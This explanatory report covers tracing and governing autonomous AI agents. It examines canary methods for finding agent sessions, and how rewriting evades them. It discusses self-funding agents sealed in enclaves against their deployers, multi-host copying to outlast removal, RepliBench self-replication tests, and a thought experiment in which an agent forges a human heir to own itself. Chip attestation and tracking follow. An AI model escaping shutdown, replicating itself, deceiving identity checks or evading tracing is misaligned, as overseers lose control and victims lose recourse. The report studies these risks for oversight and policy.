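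The investigator plants a distinctive signal, or *canary*, for the vendor to find in its logs. If the agent's operator is not trying to hide, an unusual reference code in a support message is enough, and the vendor can find the account with a simple text search. In the tests, the search recovered every code that the researchers put into a conversation.

An operator who expects this could reword all incoming text before it reaches the model, which would destroy the code. The researchers therefore also use *semantic* canaries, which are features of the content, such as the caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. The investigator lists such features, secretly picks a few at random and works them into what the agent reads. The vendor then uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of the chosen features within a narrow period. A single feature, such as an angry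 caller, may be common, but five particular features at the right moment should be much rarer.

The researchers tested conversational agents, web-reading agents and a hacking agent that attempted fifteen purpose-built security challenges. The table gives the share of marked sessions that the method found when the investigator planted five features. A "false match" is an unmarked session that the method identified as marked.

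| Type of agent | Features needed for a match | No evasion | General rewording | Targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knows the full list of possible features, but not which ones the investigator chose, can nearly defeat the method in conversations through targeted rewriting. Planting more features helps. With nine, the method still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of messages and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers, which could include details a scam agent needs, such as the victim's name and bank balance. The operator could instead ignore every suspicious message, but in one test that also meant discarding 84% of ordinary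 conversations.

The false-match rate in the table matters more than it appears to, because a vendor may have many sessions open at once. If 10,000 unrelated conversations fell within the search period, a rate of 1.5% would return about 150 innocent sessions along with the guilty one. A stricter setting with nine features cut the false matches to 0.2%, or about 20 sessions, but found only 79% of marked conversations. The investigator could instead repeat the test at the original setting with different features and keep only the sessions that matched both times. This would leave about two innocent sessions if the errors were independent. The errors are probably not fully independent, since someone who writes oddly in one message tends to do so in the next. The researchers present the result as a list of candidates for review, and a vendor that closed accounts after a single match would punish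 many innocent customers.

Some of the results may also overstate the classifier's accuracy. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking agents is based on only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data, and the researchers did not run a comparison with equal lengths.

The method works only if the vendor keeps its logs, links them to accounts, runs the search and does not warn the customer. An investigator who does not know which vendor the agent uses has to ask several, and if even one vendor does not cooperate, criminals could choose it. The method cannot reach operators who run the model themselves, but it does cover companies that host open models for others, so choosing an open model is not enough to avoid it. A successful search leads to an account, and the name on that account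 is only as reliable as the vendor's identity check.

### Where anonymous customers would go

If every large cloud provider and model vendor had to verify its customers, most people who now rent without thinking much about anonymity would give their names. They include hobbyists, small firms and owners whose agents cause trouble through carelessness. The checks would make these owners easy to find and make it much harder to rent thousands of chips secretly.

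Customers who strongly want anonymity for lawful reasons would have worse options. The journalist might move to a small foreign provider or a pooled machine, where her source's files would be stored on a stranger's computer. If the foreign provider then began checking customers so that it could keep buying chips, she would have to give her name or stop using it.

Criminals would have more options and, judging by MaxiDed's records, would pay for them. Its customers paid a markup of around half, and most of their servers ran for the full time they had paid for. Some criminals would use small providers or intermediaries that rent from respectable companies. Others would pay nominees, based on the earlier cost comparison. Rules for only the largest providers would miss much of this, so a mandate would have to require resellers to identify their customers and hosting companies to find out who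 was reselling.

Stricter checks would also make stolen accounts more valuable, because those accounts have already passed. Providers can reduce the damage with spending limits and quick warnings of unusual use, which require no new identity information. Tracing an agent to a stolen account leads to the victim, but it still helps because the provider learns which account to shut off. Shutting it off stops the agent, at least until its operator finds another account.

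## AI agents that pay for their own computing

The nominees, stolen accounts and criminal hosts described so far all serve a person who wants the computing. An AI agent that earned its own money and paid its own bills could keep running without such a person. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call such a system a *self-sovereign agent* and expect it soon, but they acknowledge that no complete example exists yet. The best-documented experiment had known founders, who could switch it off. Forgotten computing that nobody owns, like the dead engineer's trading agent, may well exist already. Nobody appears to have counted such cases, and a harmless one would attract no attention.

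### How an agent pays its way

Most agents' computing is charged to their owner's bank card. A self-funding agent instead has a cryptocurrency *wallet*, which is essentially a private key that authorises payments on a public ledger called a *blockchain*. Whoever holds the key controls the money without needing a bank's approval, so the holder can be a program. Customers, donors or speculators pay into the wallet, and the agent uses the money to pay for its server and for access to a model.

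Some sellers of computing already accept cryptocurrency. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a marketplace in which chip owners would list their capacity on a blockchain and AI agents would bid for it from their own wallets.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor provides the accounts, the computing and the money, and can end the agent by withdrawing any of them. An agent reaches the second level when its expected income covers its costs:

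income ≥ model access + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

A self-funding agent is still easy to stop, because the company that hosts it can turn it off no matter how much money it has. An agent at the third level avoids this by keeping several copies running with different hosts and starting new ones faster than anyone removes the old ones. At the fourth level, it also revises its methods as markets and platform rules change.

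Removal can be slow. An agent with ten copies on the riskiest servers at MaxiDed, the criminal host, would have lost about two a month. Replacing two copies is cheap, but each of the ten needs its own income. If they all compete for the same work, the ten together may earn little more than one would alone.

### Why a deployer would lock himself out

Normally, the person who sets up an agent's wallet keeps a copy of the key and can empty the wallet at any time. Many builders want to give up that power. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), based on interviews with thirteen people who work on such agents, found that trust was the main motive. People who send money to an agent, or buy a digital token linked to it, fear that the founder will sell out and disappear, and they are more willing to pay if the founder can't do so.

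To keep the deployer from spending its money, an agent usually generates its payment key inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. The key never leaves the enclave, so the deployer has no copy to sign payments with. The same method works for passwords. One developer told Hu and colleagues that he could not get into his own agent's email or Twitter account.

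An enclave protects the agent's secrets, but the host can still switch off the machine. The deployer may also have kept some influence through the rules for updating the software. The same developer described systems in which a single key, a group of people acting together or a vote of token holders controls updates. An agent advertised as sealed may therefore be controlled by one person, by a group or by nobody.

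Developers can also be locked out of an agent temporarily. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he, whose social-media and wallet credentials originated in an Intel enclave and stayed there. No developer could act as the agent during the run, but a timed release made the credentials recoverable afterwards.

### Three experiments

The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in June 2024 with its own Twitter account and wallet. It asked for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to Hu and colleagues, its fans then created a *memecoin*, a cryptocurrency with no purpose beyond speculation, which briefly reached a total value of $1 billion. The agent could easily have paid for its computing, but its money came from gifts and speculation rather than useful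 work. Ayrey considered putting its assets into a charitable trust, so he evidently still had considerable control over them.

Tee_hee_he was a purer test of sealing. It appears to be the experiment published as *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, which some papers credit to Nous Research and others to Flashbots, both technology groups. Hu and colleagues call that experiment economically self-sustaining, but they give no income or cost figures to support this.

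Spore.fun is much better documented. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out servers with secure enclaves, launched it in December 2024 as a contest for survival among AI agents. Hu and Rong followed it for four months for *Spore in the Wild* (2025), collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent and interviewing two of the developers. Each agent issued its own memecoin and used the proceeds to pay rent for its enclave. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent created offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent's program ended.

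The original agent had thirteen descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. It had evidently paid its rent for almost five months, though Hu and Rong do not publish a full account of income and costs. Its money came from people buying its coin during a craze for such coins.

The developers intervened repeatedly, although Phala describes the agents as evolving without human intervention. Traders with fast software bought so much of each new coin at launch that too little was left for ordinary buyers, and the developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to stop them. They also kept a switch that could terminate any agent. A separate automatic rule made the server stop running an agent whose coin had lost value for two weeks. Phala both ran the experiment and rented the agents their computing, so the project did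 not test whether an agent could rent from a supplier with no interest in its success.

The agents could also be misled about what they owned. Pranksters repeated a claim about one coin in an agent's Twitter feed until the agent treated the coin as its own. Twitter, by then called X, had power over the agents too, because it required a verified phone number for accounts using its developer tools and could suspend any account it considered inauthentic.

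One builder whom Hu and colleagues interviewed thought most of today's agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or access to a model. Another accepted legal responsibility for an agent's behaviour because his team controlled whether it ran, even though outsiders had launched its coin. Dias Ferreira proposed that an agent's owner is whoever can shut it down. By that test, Spore.fun's agents had an owner throughout.

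### A monthly budget

An agent that uses a hosted model needs little money. Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax, which reports that its model can run continuously for about $1 an hour, or about $730 a month. The agent also needs an ordinary server, which typically cost $95 a month from MaxiDed, or $146 if the customer wanted permission for abuse. Those server prices are from 2018 or earlier, but the server is a small part of the total cost.

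An agent has to rent AI chips to avoid depending on a model vendor. The table uses the illustrative prices from the earlier examples of $2 per chip-hour from a lawful supplier and $3 from an illegal one.

| What the agent rents | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Hosted model and ordinary server | $825 |
| Hosted model and server that permits abuse | $876 |
| One AI chip, lawful supplier | $1,460 |
| Eight-chip server, lawful supplier | $11,680 |
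| Eight-chip server, illegal supplier | $17,520 |

An agent that lawfully rented an eight-chip server to run a large model would have to earn about $11,700 a month, around fourteen times as much as an agent using a cheap hosted model.

Evidence that agents can earn even the smaller sum is thin. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post whose author claimed that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would make about $870 a month, which is $45 more than the cheapest arrangement costs but slightly less than the next one. One person's account of one good week is a poor basis for a forecast, and the budget leaves out transaction fees and paid tools.

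Freelance work looks harder. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. At that rate, a job has to pay 40 times the cost of an attempt for the agent to break even. If each attempt took five hours at $1 an hour, that would be $200. Working continuously, the agent would make 146 attempts a month and fail on more than 140 of them, and a freelance platform would surely ban it well before the month ended. Newer models probably succeed more often, and at a 25% success rate the agent would break even on $20 jobs.

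But an agent can run for years without earning anything if somebody gives it enough money at the start. The engineer who set up his agent to run for two years would have needed about $20,000 for the cheapest arrangement. Andreessen's $50,000 would last five years, and the Spore.fun survivor's balance would last more than eleven if the agent could convert it to cash at that value. On an eight-chip server, the same balance would last ten months. Anyone willing to give away about $20,000 can therefore already keep a small agent running without an owner for two years.

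An ownership mandate might affect how agents earn money as well as how much they earn. If honest businesses had to refuse unregistered agents, those agents would have to rely on gifts, speculation and crime. Qu and colleagues already worry that an agent trying to maximise income could drift into fraud or spam because they pay better, even if its creator never intended that. They think training agents to respect the law would reduce the risk but not remove it.

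### Could an agent copy itself without help?

An agent would have to move to a new host to outlast its current one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the necessary skills with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining money, computing and a model's weights, installing the model on a new machine, and keeping it running there.

AISI introduced RepliBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 groups, and tested five leading models on it. The models could rent servers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They had difficulty passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

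The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models over time on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing, but still struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

These rates exaggerate what a model could do on the open internet. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated services such as payment processors and cloud providers wherever it could. In a real attempt, a model would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI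 Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told.

The results are more than a year old, so the later steps may no longer be as hard. The autonomous intrusion into Hugging Face in 2026 showed that agents can break into a company's systems, but keeping and paying for a server for months is a different task.

RepliBench is also more relevant to an AI that escapes than to one that somebody releases on purpose. A person who releases an agent built on published weights doesn't need to steal them, and he can install the model and pass the identity checks under his own name before leaving the agent to run by itself. The agent would then have to manage only the last step, staying in operation, and with enough money in its wallet it might have to do little more than pay for its computing.

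### Suing an agent that has no owner

Courts currently look for the person or company behind a piece of software. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida case in which a federal judge let a product-liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if there were nobody to find. In its example, an agent earns enough to pay for its own server, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone.

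They suggest holding the agent itself accountable. In their view, personhood is a divisible bundle of rights and duties that societies grant for practical reasons. A company, for example, can own property and be sued, but it cannot vote. An ownerless agent could receive only the duties needed to hold it accountable, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious. This differs from the algorithmic corporation of Arbel and colleagues, which always has a human owner.

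Leibo and colleagues take the arrest of ships as their model. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind shell companies in another country, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner does not come forward, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. The agent would have to be *addressable*, meaning that it has a stable name, registration or cryptographic address through which other people can find and penalise it.

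The comparison fails on seizure, because officers can board a valuable ship in port, but a court order to sign over money would have no effect on an enclave. The authorities would have to work through companies the agent depends on, such as cryptocurrency exchanges, which can freeze funds that pass through them. Many agents would also have too little money to be worth suing. The Spore.fun survivor's $114,072 might cover a modest claim, but a victim could recover only $825 from an agent that holds just its next month's rent.

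Qu and colleagues also warn that people could use an agent with full legal personality as a shield, letting it do the harm and take the blame. They would allow courts to freeze or seize the agent's funds, but would also keep liable anyone who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it, especially if they had left out required safeguards. This would cover a deployer who deliberately gave up control of the agent, since a court could hold him responsible for that choice.

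The law could also forbid complete sealing. Builders object that a shut-off switch restores the human control the enclave was meant to exclude. But the people who put money into these agents mainly fear that the founder will take it. If freezing an agent required several independent trustees to act together, the founder still couldn't take the money, and a court would have people to give orders to. One builder interviewed by Hu and colleagues suggested something similar.

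Some agents without owners may do no harm. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts agents that pay for their own computing and sell services to humans, and points out that a self-sovereign agent is not necessarily *rogue*. A mandate would outlaw both self-sovereign and rogue agents.

### When the owner dies

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, approach the same problem through fiction. They call agents that have lost their owners *feral*, like domestic animals that have gone wild. They observe that an agent running on a blockchain stops only when it runs out of money, and that anyone who tops up its wallet, even decades later, will revive it.

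Their answer is an invented technical standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, the registered humans elect a new steward, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to abuse their own rules. A thief could bribe witnesses to certify that a living owner had died, then take her agents. Someone who already held a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the income. Worst of all, automatic inheritance could reward murder. Requiring several independent witnesses and giving the supposedly dead owner time to object would help, but each safeguard adds a notary or a court to a system designed to work without them.

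In the final round, the agent assembles a false human identity, partly by paying people to pass the checks on its behalf, and names that identity as its owner's heir. When the real owner dies, the false identity inherits the agent, which then controls itself with its paperwork in order. This is another case of the nominee problem, with the agent as the client for whom the nominee holds ownership. The two played out this thought experiment in dialogue with language models, so it cannot show how often such fraud would succeed.

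A simpler safeguard, which needs no proof of death, is a permission that expires unless the owner renews it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a human owner sign a time-limited permission for each agent, which others can check before dealing with it. If the engineer had needed to renew his permission every year, it would have lapsed nine months after he died. Businesses that checked would then have refused his agent, but the server would have kept running for another year on the rent he had paid in advance. To stop the computing as well, the host would have to check the permission and suspend the agent when the permission expired. Honest owners who forgot to renew would also lose their agents, at least for a while.

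## How hardware attestation could tie a chip to its owner

An owner's permission restrains an agent only if the company hosting it checks the permission, and a registry that records only a chip's first sale can't be used to identify later owners. Hardware attestation could ease both problems by moving part of the check into the chip. An attesting chip carries a secret key from the factory and uses it to sign statements about which chip it is and what software it has loaded. These signatures, combined with a register of owners and a licence that expires, could link a chip to a named owner for as long as it runs. Manufacturers already sell chips that can sign such statements, but the owner register and the expiring licence exist only as designs and political proposals.

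### A signed reply, step by step

Attestation uses the same kind of key pair as the signatures of the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose. The maker gives each chip its own private key, stored in circuits that software cannot read. It then uses its own master key to sign a *certificate* that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip, so anyone who trusts the maker can recognise its chips.

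When the chip starts, it measures its software before running it. Measuring a file means computing its *hash*, a short number that works as a fingerprint. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash. The chip stores these measurements where software that loads later cannot rewrite them.

The party checking the chip, called the *verifier*, then sends it a *challenge*, a random number that the verifier has never used before. The chip combines the number with its measurements, signs the result and returns it with its certificate. The random number shows that the chip produced the signature after the challenge arrived. Without it, a smuggler could record a valid reply while a server was in Malaysia and play it back every day after the server had gone to China.

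The verifier checks the chip's signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's public key. It also checks the maker's *revocation list*, which names certificates the maker no longer trusts, for instance because somebody has extracted the key. Finally, it compares the measurements with the published values for approved software. A mismatch does not necessarily mean tampering, because an outdated driver also produces one.

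In May 2026, Nvidia described a commercial version that is already running as part of Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring large collections of chips. A program on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's verification service compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds the chip's firmware (its built-in software), then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, although Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips in other ways.

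Nvidia therefore makes the chip, certifies its key and verifies its reply. A government relying on this arrangement would be trusting the company whose sales it wanted to check. It could run its own verification service, but the certificates would still come from Nvidia. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard for chips that rival states have to trust. The security design would be open source, and all the parties could monitor the supply chain.

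### What a valid reply proves

If nobody has copied the key out of the chip, a valid reply proves that this chip, running this software, answered just now, which is much better evidence than a serial number on a label. An inspector with a list of 1,000 public keys could challenge every chip in the building, and a chip put in place of a smuggled one would fail because it holds a different key.

The reference values in Nvidia's service describe the chip's firmware, not the customer's program. A system could measure the program too, but an agent is usually a general-purpose program that receives its instructions after it starts. The furniture importer's bargaining agent and a romance-scam agent might use the same program and model, in which case their measurements would be identical.

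The reply also doesn't show who is using the chip or who benefits. In the earlier example of the leased eight-chip server, it would lead to the leasing company, whether the person logged in was the software firm's employee or a thief with a stolen password. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes a similar point about tracking chips by location, since a company can use computing power abroad without importing any components. For this reason, the United States needed a separate rule on remote access.

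Usage data can fill a little of the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They used signals such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the chip was. The customers in those tests were not trying to hide their work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who do. Like a provider's billing records, such classifiers cannot show whether a chip is being used for fraud or for customer service.

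Attestation gives a verifier no information about machines that never reply, such as an unregistered server in a garage. Electricity records might reveal a large hidden site. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts. But an eight-chip server draws perhaps 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Electricity records also can't show whether a machine is training a model or simulating the climate.

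### From the chip to its owner

The maker's certificate identifies a chip but not its owner, so tying the two together would need a registry that pairs each chip's public key with the person or organisation answerable for it. The registry would have to be updated at every sale. Suppose the leasing company sells its eight-chip server to a hosting firm. The leasing company reports the sale, and the hosting firm accepts the chips under its own verified identity. The registry's staff establish who controls the hosting firm, send a challenge to the eight chips at their new address and record the new owner. If the leasing company stays answerable until the buyer accepts, it has a reason to complete the transfer. Without that rule, any owner in trouble could claim to have sold the chips to somebody untraceable.

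Some owners will still fail to report a sale. An *operating licence* would discourage this. The licence is a short file, signed by the licensing authority, that identifies the chip and sets an expiry date. The chip holds the authority's public key in permanent memory, so it can check the signature itself. When the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down. To renew it, the owner would have to confirm their identity and let the authority challenge the chip again.

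Expiring licences would greatly reduce the value of a smuggled chip. Suppose licences last 90 days and a smuggler sells a $25,000 chip on the day of renewal. At 8,000 hours a year, the chip would run for about 1,970 hours before it stopped, and at the lawful rate of $2 an hour, that time is worth about $3,900. With a 30-day licence, it would be worth about $1,300. Nobody would pay the usual black-market premium for a chip that stopped after three months unless they expected to renew its licence or defeat the mechanism.

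Renewing the licence is easier for a buyer with a willing nominee. The Malaysian company that first bought the chip could keep renewing the licence while the chip was in China. To prevent this, the authority would have to check the chip's location at each renewal.

Short licences catch such cases sooner, but they make honest owners more dependent on the authority. If owners renewed 90-day licences every 30 days, the authority would have at least 60 days to repair a broken renewal system before any lawful chip stopped. With one-day licences, it would have a few hours. Foreign owners would also have to consider whether the authority might deliberately withhold renewal.

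An expiry date requires a clock that the owner cannot turn back. Ansari describes a design that avoids the clock by giving the chip a *usage allowance*, which falls with each authorised computation. An allowance of 2,000 hours at full speed would last a busy chip about three months. But a smuggler could store the chip without using up any of its allowance.

A licence on a chip binds the chip's owner, and the owner of a rented chip is the host. If the retired engineer's trading agent had run on a rented AI chip, the host would have kept renewing the licence after the engineer died, and the agent would have kept trading. The chip registry would at least have identified the host as the party to ask. The host would have to keep a record of which account used which chip and when, and a regulator would have to combine that record with the registry to identify the customer.

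### Secure enclaves

Attestation can also cover the customer's own program if it runs in a secure enclave, the protected area that held the payment keys of some self-funding agents. Before sending anything private, the customer challenges the enclave, which returns a signed measurement of the program inside it. If the measurement is correct, the customer sends the key that unlocks the data. The processor decrypts the data only inside the enclave and encrypts whatever it writes to ordinary memory.

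According to Petrie and colleagues, the confidential computing that cloud companies sold in April 2025 did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, which left customers with the largest models the least protected. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs.

Hiding work from the host can help oversight. A developer could allow its model to run only on particular devices, with its safeguards in place and its weights encrypted so that a dishonest host could not copy them. Fewer copies would circulate beyond anyone's control. A company could also prove that it had stayed under a computing limit when training a model, without disclosing the exact amount it used or its method. The journalist could rent a server without exposing her source's files to the server's owner.

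The same protection would keep a host from reading what the agent was writing, even if the host suspected a scam. It would also hinder Fagan's bounty hunters, who need decrypted access to claim an ownerless AI.

Before starting the enclave, the host could require that the program's measurement appear on an approved list, but customers who write their own programs would then have to submit every new version. A lighter rule would require each program to include a component that attaches the owner's certificate to everything the agent sends. The host could use the measurement to check that the component was there, without reading the messages. This rule would work for honest hosts and for those that fear inspection, but a criminal who owned the machine would be his own host and could skip the check.

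### Timing a chip's replies

A signed reply can also limit where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. If *t* is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and *v* is the speed of the signal, then

distance ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 2,000 km in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the verifier's server. A signal through air or space can approach 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. A verifier who wants certainty would use the larger figure.

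Someone can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip can appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a signal traveling at the speed of light would take about 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a 40-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore on a congested network.

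The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, a chip in the next room looks as if it could be 400 km away by fibre. Verifiers can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. They can also narrow down its location by using servers in several cities, since the chip must lie within range of all of them.

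Timing works well for telling Malaysia from China but poorly near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China. To rule out that a chip had crossed the border, a server in Hanoi would need a reply within one millisecond, and a chip still in the city might miss that because of ordinary signing and routing delays. The authority would have to visit such sites or accept the uncertainty.

The test needs the signature because without it, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. With the key inside the chip, the computer would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which would measurably lengthen the response time.

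Companies may already use something like this on their own equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* repeats a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Alphabet tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. Unlike Alphabet, a smuggler does not want the chips to be found.

### Fleet Intelligence

Some designs only report on a chip, while others can also stop it. Fleet Intelligence, the largest deployment so far, only reports. When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, it was an optional tool that customers installed to monitor power, temperature and faults. It could read data from the GPUs but not change their settings. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*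 pointed out that the company could not have switched off smuggled chips even if the software had revealed them.

Nvidia made the tool less optional during 2026. In November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the software at all *neoclouds* (cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. Neoclouds will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

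Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Nvidia. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, it has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or any penalty for non-compliance. Nvidia has also not given a timetable or said exactly how audits will confirm a chip's location, according to TecnoAndroid. Earlier reporting suggested that the software estimates a chip's location partly from network delay.

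Nvidia controls the supply of new chips, and losing access to them may be enough of a penalty for a growing company. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia. He worries that Fleet Intelligence will be "another hurdle" for honest customers who have already passed background checks, but says his company will gladly adopt it if it helps them get chips.

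It is less clear who sees the data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as writing that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". According to Nvidia's own technical description, the software sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Both could be right if the records are stored on Nvidia's servers but the customer decides who may see them.

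Either way, the software covers only the machines on which somebody installs it. A smuggler would leave it off, so auditors would have to find the missing chips by comparing enrollments with sales records. If a neocloud bought 5,000 chips and enrolled 4,200, an auditor could ask about the other 800 within weeks. That would be progress, since the authorities still have not established what happened to about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. The check fails if the buyer was a shell company that dissolved before the auditor could contact it.

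### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make this kind of reporting a legal requirement. On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, giving its backers the last approval they needed. Congress had not yet released the defence bill's final text or voted on it, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

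The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or counting advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill does not specify the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company attestations and *pings*, in which a chip signals its location when it comes online. Company attestations here are declarations by the firm rather than signed replies from a chip.

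Pings look like the best method on paper. MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, concluded in September that they were also the cheapest, according to the news site Infobae. But the Commerce Department could choose a weaker method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version counted periodic on-site audits as a sufficient mechanism and gave the department up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an audit can move incriminating equipment first. Smugglers have swapped servers before visits, which supports the objection.

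The bill would not require chips to be tied to their owners. The House committee's text deals with whether chips exported to or moved within foreign countries have reached a forbidden destination, so a fraudster running a server in the United States would have no new duties. The bill also provides no way to disable a chip found in a forbidden destination, as Infobae notes.

### The dispute over feasibility

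The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

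That is one side's recollection of an unrecorded conversation, from a politician who wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's later conduct makes it more believable. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company required foreign neoclouds to install software that it says can verify a chip's location.

The association may still be partly right. It is clearly feasible to locate the chips of customers who install the software and keep it running, but harder when a customer wants to hide them. No public test appears to have shown that anyone can reliably locate hidden chips in large numbers. The House committee's text allowed for this by requiring only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

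Trade groups also argue that compulsory tracking would put off foreign buyers and cede more of the market to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. How many buyers would leave depends on how good the Chinese chips are. A buyer with no comparable alternative would probably accept a location check, but a chip that could disable itself would be harder to sell.

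### Designs that can refuse to run

A report only helps if someone acts on it, so it is of little use when the chip is in a country that will not cooperate. Foster has always wanted more than reporting. In May 2025 he proposed that chips use signal timing to prove their location and not start without the proper export licence. Tom's Hardware judged the startup block significantly harder to build than the location check, and the Chip Security Act includes only the location check.

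Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and each chip would verify its licence before connecting. He has not published any text, so it is unclear who would issue the licences, how long they would last and whether they would name an owner. A licence meant only to control exports would depend on whether the chip is in a permitted country. The same mechanism could enforce an ownership rule if renewal also required a verified owner.

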